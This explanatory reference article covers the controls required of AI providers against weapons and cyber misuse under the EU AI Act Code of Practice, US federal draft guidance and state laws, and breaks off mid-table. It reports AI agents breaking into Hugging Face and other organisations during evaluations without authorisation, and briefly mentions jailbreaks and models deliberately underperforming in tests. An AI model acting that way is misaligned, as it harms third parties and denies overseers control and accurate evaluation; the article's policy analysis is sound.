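# Catastrophic misuse and cyber misuse of AI: what controls can reasonably be required of providers

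## What catastrophic misuse and cyber misuse mean for a provider

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, code and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in many fields. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops such a model and offers it to others. A downstream company builds a product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant, on a model that someone else developed.

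The same AI model serves chemists, programmers, schoolchildren and, occasionally, people who want to do serious harm. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cyber misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to prepare or carry out attacks on computer systems. A safeguard is any measure that makes either kind of misuse harder.

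Catastrophic misuse and cyber misuse can overlap, since an attack on a hospital network or a power grid can also kill people, but compliance documents list them separately. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers of the most capable models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, has one entry for CBRN risks and another for cyber offence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidelines, has one appendix for chemical and biological misuse and another for cyber misuse. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separates the categories in an example policy for a hypothetical developer. AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, also separates them, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint.

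### Why the two are listed separately

One reason is that help with the last steps towards a weapon rarely has an innocent purpose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which sorts chemical and biological tasks by how much legitimate use they have, rates help with turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it as predominantly harmful, with "very limited legitimate applications". It finds no legitimate use for help with evading biosecurity controls, apart from tests of models and systems. The case is much weaker for the biology that comes before these steps. The Institute classes laboratory assistance and the synthesis of scientific literature as dual-use, because the same help speeds up ordinary research. A provider that refused this help too would block medical research.

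Nearly all cyber requests are ambiguous. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code reads the same whether the person maintains the code or means to attack it. The two cases differ in intent and authorisation, and neither appears in the text of the request. The institute concludes that organisations may be unable to stop such misuse fully without also blocking some benign work.

The harms also differ in how reversible they are and how they accumulate. The European Commission treats damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a factor in deciding whether a risk is systemic, and few harms fit that description better than a pathogen that has begun to spread between people. Victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems and repair the flaw, but they cannot recover a stolen secret. Cyber misuse can also scale, because once an attacker automates a step, repeating it requires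 no additional physical labor. Much of the harm therefore builds up over many attacks, whereas the fear about weapons is of a single event. For this reason, the U.S. AI Safety Institute wants safeguards against the gravest chemical and biological risks to work well from the first day a model is available.

Neither definition covers attacks on AI systems themselves, as opposed to attacks carried out with them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) deals with securing AI systems against threats such as data poisoning, the corruption of the material a model learns from. Both definitions also exclude accidents, such as when a careless laboratory worker follows bad advice from a model, although the EU's CBRN category includes accidents as well as attacks.

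A model's own unauthorised acts are a third kind of risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to METR's investigation of August 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that July. No user asked for those break-ins. The European Commission classifies such behaviour separately, as loss of control. Some remedies overlap, since a sealed test environment or a well-guarded data centre helps against both rogue employees and rogue models, but checking who the customers are does not stop an agent from acting without authorisation inside the company.

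### Where a provider can act

A provider has six main points of control, and they follow the life of a model roughly in order.

Before training starts, a provider can remove data that would teach the model dangerous skills. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives biological sequence data as an example. If the model never learns these skills, the provider does not have to stop users from drawing on them. But the same data may also support legitimate science.

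The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model to decline harmful requests. This can fail because it changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and the institute describes such safeguards as often brittle.

Filters are classifiers that check the request, the answer or both, and flag or block what looks harmful. A classifier can be a separate model or a detector inside the main one. Filters can catch harmful content that refusal training missed.

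With account checks and monitoring, a provider requires an account, looks at a user's activity over time rather than at single messages, and can suspend the user. This matters most for cyber misuse, where a provider can tell little from one request. The institute suggests cheap automated scanning first, then human review of what the scan flags, which saves money and means employees read fewer private conversations. Even so, a security researcher's account can look much like an attacker's.

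A provider can offer tiers of access instead of giving everyone the same model. Under trusted access, vetted users receive capabilities that remain blocked for everyone else. The provider can also give defenders a new model some weeks before releasing it to the public. How much this head start helps depends on how quickly defenders use it, and organisations are often slow to fix known flaws.

The last point of control is the security of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the provider's filters, account checks and tiers no longer apply, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals. Most of the other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. A provider that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, deliberately gives up this point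 of control.

The provider does not hold all six alone.

| Point of control | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Training data | The provider; a downstream company for any data it adds in further training |
| Refusal training | The provider; a downstream company that retrains the model can strengthen or weaken it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the service: provider, cloud host or downstream company |
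| Account checks and monitoring | Whoever signs up the users |
| Tiers of access | The provider, and a downstream company for its own customers |
| Security of the weights | The provider together with the cloud host that stores them |

The fourth row causes the most trouble in practice. A provider that sells access through a downstream company may see a stream of requests from one business customer and know nothing about the people making them. The downstream company knows its customers but usually did not train the model and may know little about what it can do. The institute therefore advises them to share information along the chain. Users control none of the six points on a hosted service, though they can report misuse and flaws. With an open-weight model, by contrast, whoever downloads it decides which safeguards stay on.

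### Three forms of requirement

A rule about any of these points can take one of three forms, and the European chapter happens to contain all of them.

An outcome requirement specifies a result and lets the provider choose how to achieve it. Under the European Commission's chapter, a provider may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This approach suits a field in which techniques change every few months. Its weakness is that the provider initially decides what "acceptable" means, by writing and justifying its own criteria.

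A process requirement specifies the steps a provider must take before placing a model on the market. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. An inspector can verify that the provider took these steps, but the provider can take them all and still reach a wrong conclusion.

A requirement for a named control is the most concrete of the three because it specifies what the provider must install. For example, the chapter's rules for protecting unreleased weights include encryption with at least 256-bit security. Compliance is easy to check, but a fixed list of controls becomes outdated, and a company may install everything on it and still have a gap that its drafters didn't foresee. The Commission therefore treats the named security controls as defaults, which a provider may depart from if it achieves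 the same objective in another way.

### Marginal risk and uplift

How much a provider should do depends on its model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what already exists, given search engines, other tools and other models. A model that repeats a recipe found in every library adds little. Uplift is narrower than marginal risk and means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. In an uplift study, researchers give people a safe stand-in for the harmful task and measure how well they do with the model's help, ideally compared with a group that doesn't have it.

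The U.S. AI Safety Institute works through a simple case for cyber misuse. Suppose a model automates a task that now takes up 20 per cent of an attacker's working time. Each operation then needs only 80 per cent of the time it used to, and in the same period the attacker can attempt

1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25

times as many operations. If the harm rises in step with the number of attempts, the new level is 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the difference, 0.25 times the baseline. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so linear. Each extra target may be harder to break into than the last, which would make the figure too high. Cheaper attacks may also tempt more people to try, which would make it too low.

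Counting attempts makes no sense for a rare catastrophe, so the calculation changes:

marginal risk = impact × (probability with the model − probability without it)

In an invented example, a model raises the yearly probability of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The marginal risk is ten expected deaths a year. If the true increase were ten times larger, the marginal risk would be a hundred expected deaths a year, and no experiment can distinguish between those two increases. Estimates of this kind rest on expert judgement and past cases, and the formula makes them look more certain than they are.

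Uplift does not translate directly into marginal risk either. Serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A novice who plans an experiment better still needs materials, equipment and the will to carry out an attack, and controls on the materials may do more to prevent one than any safeguard in the model. But a small uplift matters more when it reaches many people.

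The baseline for comparison is also disputed. A provider whose rivals already offer a similar model can argue that its own release adds almost nothing. The argument is sound for one release, and the European rules partly accept it. They exempt a model from the chapter's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it. But if providers across an industry keep making this argument, it could justify many small increases in risk that add up to a large one. A fixed reference point helps prevent this. The European Commission lets a provider claim lighter duties by comparison with an earlier model only if that earlier model predates the code or has been fully assessed, and if there are no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

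### When a requirement is reasonable

The official texts use a few broad terms to describe how much to ask of providers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lets organisations meet its objectives in whatever way they consider "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. The European Commission also uses both words and adds "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. These definitions give a general direction but little help to a company deciding whether to buy a filter or check passports.

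In this reference, a requirement is reasonable if a provider can meet it now, it lowers the risk, an outsider can check it, and its burden on legitimate users is proportionate. Neither document sets out these four tests in this form or order.

Whether a provider can currently meet a requirement depends on the technique and the company. No provider can guarantee that every jailbreak will fail, because nobody knows how. A large provider can run filters on its own service. But a small downstream company may have no access to the model's internals and no biologists on staff, so it may be unable to carry out a duty that is reasonable for a large provider.

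Providers need separate evidence that a safeguard lowers the risk. The institute advises them to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it, for instance by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat it. A safeguard's value is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. A filter that stops only people who would have failed anyway prevents very little harm, even though it scores well in a report.

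Outside checking looks like the weakest part of the present arrangements. Several providers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria and found that the thresholds often lack measurable conditions. An outsider cannot establish whether a company kept a promise based on such a threshold. The European Commission's chapter goes further and provides for independent evaluators with access to the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards. A provider can proceed without them if an early search finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

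Whether a control's burden is proportionate depends on the kind of misuse. A provider can refuse to help anyone disperse a nerve agent, and accept some false alarms, because the refusal places almost no burden on legitimate users. But refusing to look for flaws in software would take a useful tool away from the people who repair them. Reasonable requirements for cyber misuse therefore have to rely more on who is asking and what they do over time, which reduces privacy for every user and makes things harder for independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

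## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made protection against misuse a legal duty for the companies that develop the most capable models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against digital and physical intrusion. CSET calls the Act relatively vague about how to do this. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which safeguards to install.

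The Act treats a risk as systemic if it comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the companies that use the model. Those conditions are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a fragment of training text about the length of a short word. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is

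6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25

and the presumption applies. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the line, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Training computation is easy to estimate but only a rough guide to misuse. A smaller model with an unusual amount of biology in its training data could be more dangerous than a larger one and still fall below the line.

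The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to supply the missing detail. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55, and two shorter chapters cover transparency and copyright. Providers must comply with the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. According to CSET, signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, and CSET expects the Commission to look for similar depth and rigour. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

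### Which misuse the Code covers

Every signatory has to assess four risks, however remote it thinks they are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Commission defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the harm they could do. The definition covers every stage from the design and acquisition of a weapon or material to its release and use.

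The definition of cyber offence has the same structure but a higher threshold. It covers enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure. Its examples are automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), use in live operations and scaling up attacks. A model that helps a petty criminal steal one shop's password would probably fall outside this definition, but one that automates the same theft against thousands of shops might fall within it.

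Both definitions cover novices who could not have attempted an attack alone and experts who can do more damage with help. In both cases the provider has to estimate uplift, but the Code does not quantify "significantly", so two providers could reach different conclusions from the same uplift study with the same results.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a signatory develops the model in the calculation above and calls it Larch. Once the company notifies the Commission that Larch exceeds the threshold, its management has four weeks to approve a safety framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. The company sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approval. While training continues, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance each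 time it has used a certain amount of computation.

Before release, the company must complete a full assessment, which starts with scenarios. In one, a small group with no training in microbiology uses Larch to plan work it could not otherwise plan. In another, a criminal gang uses Larch to find flaws in hospital software. Risk modelling means tracing each scenario step by step to see where Larch would make a difference. The company draws on published research, past incidents, interviews with experts and the abilities of models already on the market.

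The company then runs evaluations, which may include sets of questions, practical tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and must include some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It uses the results to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, it can express this estimate as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate", which, unlike a percentage, is almost impossible for later events to prove wrong.

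The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must already have divided each of the four named risks into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company must also add a safety margin, because Larch may improve after the test, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, and users may get round the safeguards.

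Suppose the framework sets the second biology tier at the point where novices with Larch's help complete 50 per cent of a set of harmless stand-in tasks, and in the study they complete 44 per cent. The company has to treat the tier as reached if its margin is ten percentage points (44 + 10 = 54), but not if it is five (44 + 5 = 49). The company chooses both the tier and the margin, and the Code sets no minimum for either.

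If the company chose the wider margin and its framework calls for stronger safeguards at the second tier, Larch's risk is now unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed with developing the model, using it internally or releasing it. It must hold Larch back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. After release, the same measure may require the company to withdraw or recall the model.

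Measure 5.1 governs the choice of safeguards. They must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks or against people who retrain the model. The Commission gives eight examples:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering requests and answers
- training the model to refuse
- opening access in stages, for instance to vetted users first
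- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk
- mathematical guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safer
- newer methods, such as ways of making a model's reasoning visible

None of the eight safeguards is compulsory. Larch's provider could install no filter if it could show that refusal training and account checks were robust enough without one. To establish a breach, an official would therefore have to show that the safeguards as a whole were too weak for the risk, judged by the provider's own criteria for acceptable risk. Pointing to a missing filter would not be enough.

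Suppose the company adds a filter and restricts some biology functions to vetted laboratories, and the second assessment finds the risk acceptable. Under Commitment 7, it then sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. For Larch, one such condition might be the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that works for most harmful requests in a field. The report must also compare the model's risk at full ability with its risk when safeguards are in place, which records how much the company claims the safeguards help. For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

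The company can release Larch without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release. Larch could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any official has seen the complete evidence. The company must then send an updated report at least every six months while Larch is among its most capable models, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace Larch. It must also revise the report after a serious incident.

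### What counts as proof

The Code is stricter about evidence that safeguards work than about the safeguards themselves. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. If Larch would be unacceptable without its filter, the company has to examine whether the filter works as planned, whether anyone has already got round it and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A filter may stop working, for example, once users share a new jailbreak. The Code doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

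Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Without it, a model may look harmless because the testers used it badly or because it deliberately underperformed. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and match the skill of the misusers in the company's own scenarios. If the cyber scenario involves a professional gang, the testers need comparable tools around the model and perhaps a retrained version of it. A company whose scenarios included only lone amateurs would face an easier test, though the state-of-the-art minimum limits how much easier.

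The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Commission defines them as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, which may be hard for most specialist firms to achieve when the providers are their main customers. The AI Office published a report on its workshop on the subject, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators must have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

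The company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when Larch is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. To qualify, Larch must raise no new kind of scenario, score at most trivially higher on the relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The second is when the company searches for evaluators and fails to find any, and a public call open for 20 business days can count as the search. This exception was sensible in 2025, when few such evaluators existed, but it also rewards a company that doesn't search very hard.

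After release, the company must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Larch, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These evaluators have a real chance to contradict the company, because it may not take legal action against those who follow its published rules for reporting flaws, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

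The burden on legitimate users receives much less attention. Signatories recognise in the recitals that good methods should reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. But no measure expressly requires a provider to count the harmless requests that its safeguards block. A provider could meet every test of robustness by refusing half of all microbiology requests, including harmless ones, and its Model Report might not show this.

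### When a provider need not protect the weights

Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. At a minimum, they must guard against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. They must also guard against insiders and any other attackers they expect. For a leading provider, those would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

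The security commitment does not apply at all to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The exemption covers only security, so the model's provider must still assess the risk of misuse and install safeguards.

The Code doesn't specify which abilities to compare when deciding whether a model is "inferior." Larch might be worse than an open-weight model at programming and general knowledge but better at virology. A cautious provider would claim the exemption only if Larch were weaker in every dangerous field. Each stronger open-weight release can also exempt more closed models from the commitment, without any change in the rules.

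### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X, the group behind the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta remains subject to Article 55 but has to show by other means that it complies.

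Kaplan's complaint is partly accurate. CSET, which welcomes the chapter, also says that it goes far beyond what the industry was doing in 2025. Even so, a company that thinks a measure exceeds the Act can decline to sign and instead defend a different method, though it loses the certainty that signatories have. CSET adds that the chapter may influence practice well outside Europe, because few companies would train a separate model of this size for each jurisdiction.

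A related complaint is that the duties could apply to too many companies. The independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. Yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. Duties that suit OpenAI could then apply to a company whose model is nowhere near the frontier. To correct the scope without changing the duties, the chairs proposed that the Commission raise the threshold, consider capability as well as computation, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Code already lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports, which reduces paperwork, but they would still have to pay for the evaluations.

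Other critics find the Code too loose, chiefly because providers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. CSET replies that a provider must fix its criteria in advance, so it can't adjust them when a profitable release is approaching. This is only partly convincing, because a provider may update its framework and could raise a tier before a model reaches it. But it has to record how and why it made the change, and the AI Office receives the new version. The Code also requires measurable tiers, which addresses one of the faults Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks they assessed.

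Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

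The public sees even less than the AI Office. Providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers have a good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a filter would help people defeat it, but that reason doesn't apply to the level of risk a company considers acceptable.

For misuse, the more serious objection is that the Code is too loose. If a threshold covers too many companies, the Commission can raise it without rewriting the chapter. A criterion that a provider wrote for itself is harder to correct, and it restrains the provider only if officials have the legal power and the staff to challenge it.

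### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four main articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through others, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
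| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The Commission can also fine providers for giving false or incomplete answers or refusing access to a model, so a provider can't safely ignore a request. Before the Commission orders measures under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Companies that build on someone else's model may complain to the AI Office about the provider, which gives the Office evidence from outside the provider.

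The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, all of which bear directly on misuse. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

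The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents then drew the Commission's attention to models acting without authorisation. In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said publicly that it could recall models in extreme cases. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's own outlet had not verified the report.

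On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. According to Uuk, these covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and any changes the companies had made to their risk assessment and security. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained to journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. Under the Code, a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

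Lawyers and officials disagree about how far the Act applies to a company's own testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption covers testing. In an AFP report, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four EU lawmakers similarly complained that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for misuse by customers, who normally get access only to models already on the market. It could matter if weights are stolen before release.

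In December 2026 Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

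Formal proceedings would also strain the AI Office, which has to judge evidence from companies with far more technical staff. The office employed around 125 people in the autumn, according to the AFP report, while the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 200 to implement the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports, so officials now have some way to check the two companies' claims about their most capable models.

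## United States: federal draft guidance and state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The federal government has published detailed advice on preventing misuse, but no company has to follow it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with penalties. These laws let each company choose its safeguards and mostly require it to publish its own safety policy and follow it.

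### What the federal guidance recommends

The federal guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and cannot punish companies that ignore them. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

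Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the institute had used to define the models covered. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since published tests of models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The second draft therefore shows what federal specialists in early 2025 thought a provider should do, but it may not reflect current federal policy.

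The institute sets seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse before developing the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

A company starts by writing threat profiles. Each profile names a likely attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the company forecasts its abilities from "proxy models", similar models already in use. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares this with what the same attacker could do using existing tools.

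That comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the only kind of risk the document covers. A company with an unremarkable model can therefore do much less. For chemical and biological misuse, the institute considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may give malicious people abilities they don't already have. In other cases, a comparison with existing models is usually enough. This keeps the burden proportionate, but it also means a company's own early forecast largely determines how much of the guidance it applies.

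The advice on red-teaming is more practical than most official writing on it. Testers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. Any harmless stand-in task should be at least as easy as the real one, because failure at a harder task would prove very little. Where real attackers would have more time or skill than the testers, the company should compensate, for instance by giving the testers extra access or splitting a complex task into parts.

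The company then allows a safety margin between its estimated risk and the risk it expects in the real world, since attackers may find new ways to misuse the model or get around its safeguards after release. The margin should be wider where the harm would be more serious or the estimate is less certain. If the risk is still too high, the company should consider delaying or limiting the release. The institute recommends that, after release, the company reward people who report flaws and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

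For each practice, the institute also lists the records that would show whether a company had followed it, such as who was on the red team, how long they had and how far they got. An auditor could work from these lists, though no federal rule assigns anyone to do the audits.

Two appendices apply the guidance to particular kinds of misuse. Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, describes three non-state attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The company asks what each could do with the model's help, given their laboratory experience, time, access to materials and skill at evading safeguards. The institute expects the government to help, because officials know more than the company about who might attack and how. Appendix E covers cyber misuse, where the institute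 gives more weight to scale, as in the earlier example of a model that does 20 per cent of an attacker's work.

The institute calls safeguards brittle and notes that a model trained to refuse will often comply if someone rewords the request or adds text to it. It also says that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions. In a footnote, it accepts that the state of the science may make some of its objectives hard to achieve fully. On that evidence, lawmakers in early 2025 would have had little basis for setting a pass mark for safeguards.

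### What critics wanted changed

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, commented on the first draft. They thought a developer would struggle to tell whether the guidance applied to its model. Its definition of a covered model includes large models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security or public safety. At least 180 published models met the measurable parts of the definition, such as size, but the researchers thought few, if any, posed a serious risk at the time. They suggested listing kinds of models that were probably covered, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and kinds that were not, such as those that handle only images. The institute kept the definition in its second draft.

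Schuett and colleagues also objected to deciding whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a maximum acceptable risk. They wanted the guidance to allow capability thresholds as well, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds have a practical advantage because a company can test what its model does but can only guess how often someone will try to build a weapon. For the most capable models, they recommended a published safety framework and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In the second draft, the institute recommends something close to a safety case by advising companies to set out evidence that their planned safeguards are adequate.

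In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, asked for separate treatment of predictable and context-dependent risks, attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, a way to report incidents, and advice suited to open-weight as well as closed models. The second draft of the guidance recommends reporting verified misuse to incident databases and other developers, and NIST says the institute revised the text to make it useful to developers of open models.

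### Whom the state laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the article that the original had added to state law. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the signature to 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) to 7 July.

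All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. GovAI suggested this threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Larch, the invented model in the discussion of the EU's Code, took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. It counts as a systemic risk under the EU's rules, but the three American laws would apply only if it had been trained with more than five times as much computation.

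The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model must publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model has none of these duties. California's legislators acknowledge in the law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

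Latham & Watkins compare the three laws, which differ mainly as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
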